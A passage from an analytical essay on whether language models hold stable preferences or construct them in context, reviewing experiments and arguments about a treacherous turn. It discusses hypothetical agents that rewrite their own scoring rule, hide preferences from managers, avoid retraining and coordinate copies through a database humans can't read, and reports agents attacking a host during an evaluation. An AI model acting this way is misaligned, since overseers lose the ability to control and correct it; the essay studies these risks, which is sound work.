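$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With $n = 50$, a correlation of 0.96 allows the squared movements to average almost 17, a typical movement of about four places. A model can consistently rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt, while reshuffling things of similar importance. World events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's, moved least. Animals, human lives and the model's own survival moved more, and people worried about AI would most like stable answers on the last two.

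Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranks preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death depends on the task. It did so for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, which they define as the ratio between two outcomes' scores, so an outcome that scores 4 is worth twice one that scores 2. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five settings' rates by the smallest. The result for the median pair was 2.47, averaged over the five models. Some of that gap is probably noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true rate is the same in every setting. The figure also can't be used directly to correct GPT-4o's trade of ten American lives for one Japanese life,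 because Mazeika and colleagues calculated their rates differently, by fitting a curve to how each model valued increasing numbers of lives.

Trhlik and colleagues show that a model's coherent ranking in one setting is not necessarily its ranking everywhere. This is compatible with most of the earlier findings. Large models may still rarely contradict themselves within a setting, and their broad priorities seem to carry over between settings. The bare question with no task, which Mazeika and colleagues used, is itself a setting, and in the utility experiment only the Reddit post diverged more from the others than it did. Of the three models of preference, these results favour a mixture of something like a fixed rule for outcomes that differ greatly in importance and context-dependent construction for close comparisons.

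One objection is that a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would say, much as a ghostwriter expresses opinions that aren't her own. Trhlik and colleagues tried to limit this by never telling the model to play a different person, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The objection seems to apply especially to the video script, which requires the model to speak as the user. If the objection is right, the model could have a stable ranking that it sets aside when it writes for others.

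### Whether stronger models are more sensitive

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, was the most sensitive to context by several measures. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive by most of them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity increases with capability. If so, it would complicate the finding that coherence rises with scale, because preferences would become more coherent within each task but differ more across tasks.

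| Model | Rank comparisons with a significant change | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Average movement, out of 50 places | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

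The first two columns of figures count only statistically significant changes, which may help produce the apparent trend. A decisive model gives nearly the same answer every time, so even a small shift can be significant. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models are more decisive, so these models could show more significant changes without their outcomes moving any further. The average movement fits this explanation. Claude's outcomes moved about as far as those of the smallest model. Between the 8 and 70 billion parameter Llama models, the only pair from one developer, significant changes became more common with size while the average movement fell by almost half.

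The exchange rates suggest a trend, but five models are too few to establish one. If sensitivity had nothing to do with capability, the strongest of the five would still rank first on any given measure one time in five. Claude also differs from the others in its developer and training, and it is the only one whose developer keeps the parameters private. Any of these differences could explain its position. The study by Mazeika and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it included several sizes of the same model families. None of this evidence shows whether a more capable successor to Claude would be more or less sensitive.

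### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that some of the inconsistency in models' preferences is too structured to be noise around one ranking, as random utility models assume. They had seven models with public parameters compare 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks were subjective: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit, using cases from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. The other two had correct answers: which American city has more people, and which radioactive isotope lasts longer.

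Their test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses to sacrifice an athlete over an executive in 70% of runs, and an executive over an old woman in 65%. If each person has one typical score, and the noise is independent and of the same size for everyone, then the gap between the athlete and the old woman must be the sum of the other two gaps. Since a larger gap means a more predictable choice, the model should sacrifice the athlete over the old woman at least 70% of the time. In general, whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least ½,

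$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman. But when it had to choose between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

One such triad could be a fluke, so Chawla and colleagues measured how far a model's choices fell short of the required minimum, averaged over all triples. They then generated 1,000 artificial datasets to estimate how large this shortfall would be if the choices came from one ranking plus ordinary noise. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained larger when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed, so the excess didn't come from pooling answers to different prompts. The size of the excess varied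 widely, averaging about nine percentage points for one small model's moral choices and almost nothing for another model's judgments about cities.

This doesn't contradict the finding that large models rarely have circular preferences. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 65% and A over C 60% has no circular preference, but it violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to pick A over C at least 70% of the time. It is also easier to choose between an asteroid strike and a kayak than between an athlete and an executive, so a set of 500 very varied outcomes contains many comparisons that any model would make consistently.

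Violating the condition also doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Their model allows some outcomes to have noisier scores than others, and this alone can violate the condition. Suppose $x$ has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 9, while $y$ and $z$ have means of 1 and 0 and variances of ¼. The language model will choose $y$ over $z$ 92% of the time, but $x$ over $z$ only 65% of the time, although $x$ has the highest mean. Unequal noise of this kind can't produce a circle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The case of the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore harder to explain with the Thurstonian model than the average shortfall is.

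Chawla and colleagues take their explanation from voting theory. Suppose that a model uses each of three orderings a third of the time: $A \succ B \succ C$, $B \succ C \succ A$, and $C \succ A \succ B$. Each ordering is consistent, but the model will choose $A$ over $B$ in two thirds of runs, $B$ over $C$ in two thirds, and $C$ over $A$ in two thirds. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majority votes among consistent voters can form a cycle like this. The researchers think that training may have given language models a similar mix of orderings, since the training text comes from millions of people with incompatible values. They fitted a statistical model in which the language model produces each answer by drawing one of up to five orderings, then choosing noisily according to it.

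Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture of orderings by hiding all the comparisons for some pairs and predicting them from the rest. It matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, gaining most on moral choices and isotopes and little or nothing on jokes and cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five orderings for the moral choices, although the method becomes less reliable at five in their simulations. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ordering or very little more was enough.

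Gemma's moral choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity, so several orderings can't be the whole explanation. Different pairs may also draw attention to different features. Comparing an athlete with an executive might emphasise social status, while comparing an athlete with an old woman might emphasise age. This would be context-dependent construction, with the other option as part of the context. Chawla and colleagues mention comparisons on several dimensions and noise correlated between items as rival explanations, but they test neither against their own.

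In the task of ordering 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it used most. The model presumably has no feelings about Denver's population, so the inconsistency must reflect confusion about the facts. Some apparent conflicts between a model's values could also come from confusion, which is a reason not to read too much into the word "preference".

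If Chawla and colleagues are right, a model has multiple preference orderings rather than one stored ranking or one fixed evaluation rule. Their account doesn't require the model to construct preferences, because each ordering could be settled before the question is asked, leaving open only which one the model uses. A user would see one answer and have no way to know that another ordering could easily have produced the opposite.

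### When the wording changes the choice

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect by changing the wording. They tested 82 models from 11 families on a vote about survival. In one version, everyone alive must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. In the other version, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times, with no memory of earlier answers. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% to the second.

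Almost every family moved strongly in the same direction. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. Anthropic's 14 Claude models went from never choosing it to choosing it in 71% of answers, and in the rest they refused or broke the rules of the task. The three DeepSeek models moved least, from 25% to 35%. Because Wang and Zhang set the models' randomness very low, 20 answers from one model are probably closer to one observation than to 20. The 82 models still provide plenty of evidence for a difference this large.

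Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, which is true if the reader fills some gaps. The first version omits that people who choose B will survive if most others also choose B, and the second omits that people who choose A will survive if they are in the majority. Both are natural assumptions. Neither version clearly covers every outcome of an exact tie.

A more serious difficulty is that choosing B makes sense only if enough other people choose it. If everyone reads the same text, one that emphasises everybody surviving gives a voter reason to expect more votes for B. A model with a fixed rule, such as saving as many people as possible, could therefore choose A under the first wording and B under the second. As in the economist's reply, the wording may have given the model information. A model whose fixed rule was to ensure its own survival would choose A in both cases,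 so the result counts against that rule. Beyond that, the result favours context-dependent construction, but less decisively than the size of the effect suggests. Wang and Zhang also compared only one pair of wordings.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models whether they accepted a general principle, then gave them specific cases to which it applied. A model might accept sacrificing one life to save five, for example, then face a choice about a self-driving car. The share of answers that followed a principle differed between the general question and the cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, some of the pairs compare different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose partners, and in the matching case the model plays a man choosing between two women. A model could consistently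 believe that most people prefer looks and choose money for its character. The study is weak evidence about whether models construct their preferences, though it does show that a model's answer to a general question is a poor guide to its choice in a specific case.

A model's choices may also depend on who asks. Trhlik and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially with who was asking and how. They cite the model's system card (April 2026), in which Anthropic describes its own tests of the model. The test covered one model family and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The model could be constructing its preferences in context, if different people make different considerations salient. But we would also expect this shift from an AI that has a stable ranking and conceals it from people who might change it, so we can't tell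 from the shift alone which is happening.

### Described outcomes and real options

All these experiments ask models about descriptions. When GPT-4o compares saving an AI's parameters with saving a dying child, no real parameters or child are at risk. The model represents the option and may reason about it, but it doesn't have the option in the sense introduced earlier. Many of the 500 outcomes, such as a change in interest rates, aren't even ones a model could bring about. The models had also probably met most of these ideas in training, so the experiments may not even capture a model's first encounter with them in thought.

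A model could have a stable ranking of described outcomes and still behave unpredictably when it can bring one about, because a real task contains details that a one-line description omits. It could also have unstable opinions about descriptions but act consistently when something is at stake. The worry that goals surface with capability is about systems that gain a power and can use it, and neither the best evidence for stability nor the best evidence for instability tests that situation.

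Evidence from real actions is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Training may have already given them a settled interest in whatever scores them, in which case the evaluation only gave them a chance to act on it. But an evaluation also draws attention to scoring, so agents that would have ignored a scorer during other work could have formed the aim during the evaluation. Separating these explanations would require knowing what the same agents would have done with the same access on an unscored task.

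## The argument that construction removes the hidden goal

If an AI makes up its mind about a new power only when it receives it, there seems to be nothing it could have been hiding beforehand. No single author appears to have developed this thought into a full argument, but one can assemble it from Yudkowsky's account of what a treacherous turn requires and Slovic's claim that people often build their preferences on the spot:

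1. When a system gains new options, unwelcome goals can surface only if the system already had a settled ranking of those options.
2. A system that constructs its preferences has no settled ranking of options it has yet to meet.
3. A system without such a ranking has nothing to conceal and no reason to behave well while it waits for its chance.

On this argument, the worry that goals surface with capability is weaker for an AI that constructs its preferences. In the hospital case, there would have been no fact before the software update about what the agent wanted to do with its scoring file, so managers who had watched it buy supplies for a year would not have missed a hidden goal.

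Premises 1 and 2, if true, would rule out every kind of surfacing, including surfacing without deceit. Premise 3 concerns only deceit, so it could still be useful if one of the others were false.

### Trouble without a stored verdict

Premise 1 conflicts with the fable of the smile-counter, in which the smile-counter was dangerous partly because it gained more options. The hospital agent could go wrong in the same way if it always does whatever earns the most points. It would form its view about rewriting the rule only on the morning of the update, when it noticed the new permission, but the managers would still lose control of the rule.

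Something similar has happened in a real system. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, describes an experiment with a tiny neural network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right area. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the corner. The comparison is imperfect, because the network gained no new moves. But the experiment shows that an unintended aim can surface without having been concealed, and probably without the network having had any earlier preference about mazes of that sort.

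A defender of the argument could reply that the point-counting agent did have a settled ranking, because its rule fixed the verdict in advance. But the agent also constructed its verdict on the spot, so this reply saves premise 1 by making premise 2 false. If "settled" means "already worked out and stored", premise 1 is false. If it means "fixed in advance by something in the system", premise 2 is false of every system with a fixed evaluation rule. The argument seems to work for such systems only if "settled" changes meaning between the premises. The remaining cases are systems whose construction depends on context.

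### Whether a preference can exist before its occasion

Some people would object that even these systems can have preferences about options they have never encountered. They might say that an agent already prefers something if it would reliably choose it when it encountered it. Whether they are right depends on what a preference is, and the main philosophical theories give different answers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that wanting something means being disposed to act. Janet may crave a mango but be unwilling to go shopping for one. She still wants it, because she would get one if it were more convenient. A crude version of the theory implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so philosophers often prefer a stricter version, on which a person wants something if she is disposed to do whatever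 she believes is likely to bring it about.

The stricter version distinguishes between two agents that the objection treats alike. Both would rewrite the scoring rule if they came across permission to do so during their work. If they learned of a form for requesting that permission, one would fill it in and the other would carry on with its work. The first agent already wants control of the rule. The second is not disposed to do what it believes would get it control, so by this standard it doesn't want control yet. It is only disposed to start wanting it in certain circumstances.

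Something similar is true of beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the proposition that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States as an example of what researchers call tacit beliefs. Most people have presumably never considered this, though they would agree at once. Whether or not they believed it all along, they haven't been making plans based on it. Likewise, the agent that ignores the form may be dangerous once it has the permission, but it won't scheme to get it.

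Interpretationists care less about any single disposition than about the overall pattern of behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain that, on this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is easy to use and makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. Supposing that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help, since we have no other way to know when apples have that desire. But if we suppose that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, that she won't want more after drinking a lot, and that she may want it again tomorrow. This doesn't require any particular part of her brain to store the desire.

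Suppose testers give the hospital agent permission to edit the file in 20 trial tasks. In ten, a manager asks it to clear up faults, and it rewrites the rule nine times. In the other ten, she asks it to check the controls, and it rewrites the rule once. The hypothesis that the agent wants to control its own rule correctly predicts only 10 of the 20 choices. The hypothesis that it pursues whatever the manager has just emphasised correctly predicts 18. An interpretationist should prefer the second hypothesis and conclude that the agent has no general preference for controlling its rule. If the agent had rewritten the rule in 19 of the 20 tasks, the interpretationist could reasonably say that it had wanted control even during the year when it had no access.

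Interpretationists allow for some inconsistency. Lederman and Mahowald point out that people have beliefs and desires even though they also shiver and make speech errors, which those beliefs and desires don't explain. But if a language model gave radically inconsistent answers on every subject, an interpretationist would deny that it had any beliefs.

Premise 2 is more plausible on a third view, representationalism. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe it as the view that a mental state requires an internal representation with the right role in producing thought and behaviour. On this view, an agent that has never represented the option of editing its file can't prefer it. But a language model has usually read about tampering with rules, so the question is whether something inside it also steers it towards tampering. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists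 to find such questions easier to settle, because researchers have full access to a language model's internal workings.

| Theory | The agent already prefers an option it has never had if | The hospital's testers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | it is disposed to do whatever it believes would bring the option about | whether it seeks access to the file |
| Interpretationist | the preference is part of a good explanation of its behaviour as a whole | whether the preference predicts its choices across many tasks |
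| Representationalist | something inside it represents the option and steers it towards choosing it | whether its internal workings contain such a state |

Some cases will be borderline. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* defends a dispositional theory partly because it handles "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it. An agent that rewrites the rule in some tasks and leaves it alone in others may have an in-between preference. If so, premise 2 is neither simply true nor simply false of that agent, and the managers would learn more from a list of when it rewrites the rule than from a verdict on the premise.

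Some evidence suggests that language models have settled dispositions before anyone gives them a choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. The models had stable preferences, including a tendency to avoid questions whose honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. These preferences were more coherent and stronger in more capable models, and training objectives did not explain many of them. This counts against premise 2 for choices between tasks, but it is weaker evidence about powers that a model has never had.

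In response, a defender could cite *Mind the Gap (2026)*, a study of 24 language models. When the study allowed neutral answers to choices set in concrete situations, many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between these choices and the values the models endorsed in the abstract fell to around zero or below. Forcing models to choose may therefore create rankings that they otherwise lack. But "Depends" is also a sensible answer from a model that would have a definite preference if it knew more about the situation. And an agent with permission to edit its scoring file has no neutral option, because it must either edit the file or leave it alone.

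### Goals that depend on the situation

An agent's behaviour can also vary between situations because it has a stable goal with a condition attached. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways a future AI might combine two goals. In a weighted compromise, it cares about both and trades them off. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal if some condition holds and the other if it doesn't.

Kokotajlo's example of an if-else compromise is a company that maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if there were an obvious disaster nearby and people were begging for help. A company balancing the two goals would instead donate some of its profits to relief around the world or prepare for a local disaster. Kokotajlo thinks the company in his example probably has many other "unless" clauses that never come into play. He and two colleagues gave probabilities of 80%, 90% and 80% that if-else compromises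 would feature prominently in the goals of their scenario's advanced AI. They describe themselves as extremely uncertain, so these estimates are not much evidence in themselves.

The hospital agent might follow its managers' rule unless it can change the rule, in which case it sets the rule to suit itself. A year of purchasing records would make it look loyal and would accurately show how it behaves when it can't change the rule. Its behaviour changes with the situation, as it would if the agent constructed its preferences in context, but anyone who knew about this exception could have predicted the change. Observing that an AI acts differently in different situations therefore doesn't establish premise 2.

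The agent need not have been hiding anything. Before it could edit the rule, it may have pursued the managers' goal as sincerely as the company pursues profit. It would have had a reason to deceive them only if it knew about its clause and cared, during that year, about what would happen once the clause applied. Even without deception, the managers would be unpleasantly surprised when the agent's behavior changed. Conditional goals can therefore undermine premise 2 while leaving much of premise 3 intact.

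Lederman and Mahowald's criteria suggest that it is useful to attribute a conditional goal to an agent when one or two conditions predict what it does in new tasks. If testers must add a clause for every new task, the list only records what the agent did. For example, they might say that the agent prefers to rewrite the rule if the request mentions gloves and to leave it alone if the request mentions controls. Testers could describe any consistent pattern of behaviour this way as a set of preferences that existed all along, which would make premise 2 false for trivial reasons. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is different, because chance, rather than any feature of the situation, selects the ordering that a model uses.

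Premise 2 seems most likely to be true of options far from anything in an AI's training. Kokotajlo compares AIs with two friends who profess the same values and then disagree strongly about thought experiments in a philosophy class. Either friend might have reached a different opinion after seeing a different film the day before. He thinks an AI could likewise have consistent goals within some normal range of situations, but no goals that settle what it will do outside that range. If permission to edit its own scoring rule lies outside that range, the hospital agent may have had no preference about it.

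### Time to hide a new preference

An agent that starts with no preference could still form one well before it gets the permission. Suppose the hospital agent reads in March that the June update will let it edit its scoring file. It thinks about what it would do, decides that it would rewrite the rule, and realises that the managers would withhold the permission if they knew. The agent constructed this preference, but it now has three months to hide it. We can rely on Premise 3 only if the agent forms its preference when it gets the permission. The developers might cause the problem themselves by asking the agent during a safety test what it would do with that permission.

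Concealment of this kind is also awkward for theories that define mental states by behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps his opinion private. A dispositionalist can say that he would speak up if the political climate changed, but that describes what he would do in circumstances that don't yet exist. The hospital's testers face the same difficulty, because a concealing agent differs from a loyal one in how it would act if it thought nobody could stop it.

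A defender might reply that the preference won't last until June. Goldstein and Levinstein note that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. If the agent formed its preference in one conversation in March and saved no notes, the preference would presumably disappear when the conversation ended. They also suggest that each session with a language model might produce a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. An instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another instance is writing. On this view, the agent that formed the preference in March is not the agent that receives the permission in June, so no agent spends those months waiting to act on the preference.

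This is a good reply only if the agent's conclusions vary between sessions. An agent that always maximised its points, and that cared about its points after June, would work out in each relevant session that it wanted to rewrite the rule and that it should hide this. It wouldn't need to remember the plan, just as a con artist who forgot his scheme every night would think of it again every morning because he was still the same sort of person.

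An agent that constructs its preferences in context would find it harder to keep a secret. Suppose it comes to prefer rewriting the rule in 20% of test sessions, and hides this in 90% of those. It would then reveal the preference in 2% of all sessions, and over 200 independent sessions the chance of seeing it at least once would be

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

Sessions with the same model and similar wording aren't independent, so the true chance would probably be lower. But developers would be much more likely to catch this agent than one that reaches the same conclusion every time.

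### What the defender can keep

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. Their other response to it helps the defender less. A stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varying answers, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. The apparent evidence of construction would then be evidence of lying. This seems plausible when a model's answers change with who is asking, but less so when they change with the order of the options, because few users would prefer one order to the other.

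A defender could also retreat to a narrower claim. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)*, a paper about training AI on human judgments, separates constructed preferences from "non-attitudes". Someone constructing a preference weighs legitimate considerations differently depending on the context, whereas someone with a non-attitude has no underlying preference for the variation to reveal. The hospital agent could care consistently about gloves, points and its managers' wishes without having a view about its scoring file. It would then construct a preference about the file from things it already cared about, and some of those might give it a reason to mislead people. For example, an agent that strongly wanted to avoid retraining might behave well in every test, whatever it thought about the file. To support premise 3, the defender therefore has to show not only that an AI constructs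 its preferences, but also that nothing stable beneath the construction gives it a reason to deceive.

A treacherous turn requires several things to be true at once, so the argument succeeds if construction makes some of them less likely, even if it doesn't eliminate the danger. How much less likely depends on the kind of construction and the part of the worry being considered.

| How the agent comes to its view about editing the rule | Could it hide that view in advance? | Could separate copies follow the same plan without communicating? | Could the new permission cause trouble? |
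|---|---|---|---|
| It applies a fixed evaluation rule | Yes, once it has reasoned about the permission | Yes | Yes, if the evaluation rule is a bad one |
| It has a conditional goal that the permission activates | Only if it knows this and cares about it beforehand | Yes, once they all have the permission | Yes |
| It constructs the view in context, by reasoning in advance | Sometimes, but unreliably | Probably not, unless their contexts are alike | Yes, in some contexts |
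| It constructs the view in context, only on getting the permission | No | No plan exists in advance | Yes, in some contexts |

Constructing preferences in context does most to prevent plans that many copies of an AI share. In Kokotajlo's scenario, 200,000 copies of one AI work inside its developer's company. If such copies cannot communicate, each must arrive at the plan independently. Suppose a plan to take over the hospital's scoring rule requires ten copies to keep quiet, and each would do so 70% of the time. The chance that all ten do is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, whereas ten copies of a consistent point-counter would all do the same thing.

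But Kokotajlo's copies do communicate, by writing their thoughts to a shared database in a form that humans can't read. If the hospital's copies could do this, one copy's decision to rewrite the rule would be in the others' context when they made their own decisions, and they might well come to agree. Managers could accidentally have the same effect by sending all ten copies an identical complaint about gloves. The low 3% figure depends on the copies having different experiences and not learning about each other's.

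No form of construction removes the problem of wider options. An agent with no memory, no secrets and no earlier opinion about its scoring file might still rewrite the rule the first time a nurse complains about torn gloves. It couldn't have prepared by winning the managers' trust, asking for permission to edit the file or recruiting other copies, so the managers would have a better chance of noticing and reversing the change.

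## The argument that construction makes first encounters more dangerous

An agent that has planned nothing can still choose badly, and if it makes up its mind on the spot, nobody may be able to predict when it will. This suggests that construction makes the worry about surfacing worse. No single author seems to have stated the argument in full. It can be put together from Slovic's work on constructed preferences, Carlsmith's point that developers cannot safely rehearse dangerous choices, and psychological evidence that early choices influence later ones:

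1. When an AI constructs its preference about an option in context, features that do not change the option can decide what it chooses.
2. Developers cannot reproduce in a test all the features of the situation in which an AI first really has a dangerous option.
3. The AI's first choice may last, because its later choices follow it.

If these claims are all true, accidental wording could determine what an AI does with a new power, both at first and later. Experiments on language models already support the claim about incidental features, at least for close comparisons between described outcomes. The claims about tests and lasting effects need separate support.

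### What a rehearsal leaves out

A developer can learn a fixed evaluation rule from harmless choices. If the hospital agent always does whatever earns the most points, watching it buy supplies may be enough to infer what it would do with its scoring file. If the agent constructs its preferences in context, the developer also has to know which circumstances matter. These might include whether the manager sounds worried, whether a nurse's complaint about torn gloves is still open, or whether the agent has just corrected a typing error in the same file. Twenty such features, each present or absent, make over a million combinations. Testers can sample these combinations only if they have thought of the features.

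Rehearsals also can't give the agent the real option. In a rehearsal, the agent edits a copy of the scoring file, and nothing changes on the wards. If the agent can tell that the file is a copy, every rehearsal lacks a feature of the real occasion. If the testers remove the difference by letting it edit the real file, the test is no longer safe.

Carlsmith's trust that his friend Bob would not kill him depends on thinking that Bob's character already settles the matter. If an AI constructs its preferences, this reason for confidence is weaker, because its character may not yet settle what it would do.

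### An arbitrary price that later prices follow

The best-known evidence that an arbitrary first choice can shape later ones comes from experiments on prices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. They asked each student whether she would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay. A random device determined which answer counted, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

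Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, students with above-median digits offered between 57% and 107% more than the others. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know how the products ranked, but not how much each was worth.

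Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices rather than one exact price. She refuses prices above the range and accepts prices below it. Within the range, something else determines her answer, which then becomes a precedent. If she has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she will also pay $25 for the better one. They call the initial decision "foundational" and the resulting pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because her answers fit together even though the starting point was an accident.

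The hospital agent could acquire a policy in the same way. Suppose it would certainly leave the scoring rule alone if sturdier gloves would prevent fewer than 10 injuries a year, and would certainly rewrite it if they would prevent more than 100. In between, it has no settled answer. Two copies of the agent first get permission to edit the file when the gloves would prevent 40 injuries a year. The copy asked to clear up faults rewrites the rule, and the copy asked to check the hospital's controls leaves it alone. If each treats its decision as a precedent, the first will rewrite the rule whenever the figure is above 40, and the second will refuse whenever it is below 40. Each copy could defend its policy without contradicting itself.

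Consistency is poor evidence that a preference existed before the first choice. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who remembers all her choices and insists on ranking things consistently will never contradict herself, wherever her ranking came from. This doesn't explain the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found in large language models, since they asked each question in a new conversation, but it would apply to an agent with a memory.

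To test whether the effect arose because the students knew too little about the products, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people put a price on an unpleasant 30-second noise they had just heard. They first asked some participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Each participant then stated, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept to hear noises lasting 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 60 cents among those asked about 50 cents, 40 cents among those asked about 10 cents, and 44 cents among those given no price. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with the noise did not reduce the effect.

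Even whether an agent likes or dislikes something might be open to influence. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, challenges the assumption that people reliably know whether a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant. If the researchers are right, an agent could at first treat control of its own rule as a burden or a benefit, depending on how the matter first came up.

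Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used the same procedure and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. One guess is that a lottery's stated chances and prizes give people something to calculate with. Fabio Tufano and his co-authors also found a more modest effect, according to a summary from the Nottingham School of Economics, and calls for a radical revision of economic models are premature, according to the same summary. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) reply that Tufano and his co-authors misread their own data, and that the data were entirely consistent with the original result.

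The social security result is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an irrelevant number usually influences people. It still shows what to look for, because the claim that first choices last requires both that an incidental feature moves the first choice and that later choices follow it. The disputed replications mostly concern whether the first choice moves. If it moves only slightly, less arbitrariness carries over into later choices.

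### How preferences settle, and how they fade

The noise experiment lasted about 25 minutes, too short to show whether a constructed preference becomes permanent. Consolidation, the process by which a preference formed on the spot becomes stable, needs a different kind of study.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, asked 39 students to choose between microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. Each student made 12 choices from sets of three, then rated all the ovens. Of the first six choices, 60% conflicted with the student's final ratings, compared with 49% of the last six. The students also became faster and more confident about how much each feature mattered. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that repeated choices stabilise preferences.

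The improvement is small, however. A student who picked at random from three ovens would contradict her final ratings about two times in three, so the early choices were barely better than chance. Half of the later choices still conflicted with the ratings. The measure also favours later choices because the students made them closer in time to the final ratings, so someone whose taste kept drifting would show the same improvement.

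In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 84 students chose between annoying sounds that varied in loudness, length and reward. One group began with hard choices, in which a better reward came with a worse sound. Another began with easy choices, in which one option was at least as good in every respect and better in one. The easy choices left students more confident in their later preferences, but not more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely argue that the hard choices stabilised preferences faster, although the groups' total numbers of inconsistent choices did not differ significantly. An agent that has only faced easy cases might therefore sound sure of itself about a hard one without having a settled preference.

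The strongest evidence against lasting effects comes from *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008). In the study, 28 students imagined they were looking for work and rated features of possible jobs, such as a cubicle or a short commute. They then chose between two offers. One had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but low pay and little holiday. The other had better pay and more holiday, but a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. By the time they chose, the students liked the features of their chosen offer more, and those of the other offer less, than they had at first. A week later, their ratings no longer differed significantly from the originals.

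In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of offers, the change faded within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. In the fourth, students who chose the better-paid job with the cubicle, ratings leaned towards that job by 0.31 points at the start, on a scale from −5 to 5, and by 1.19 points at the end of the session. Simon and colleagues could not explain why this group differed.

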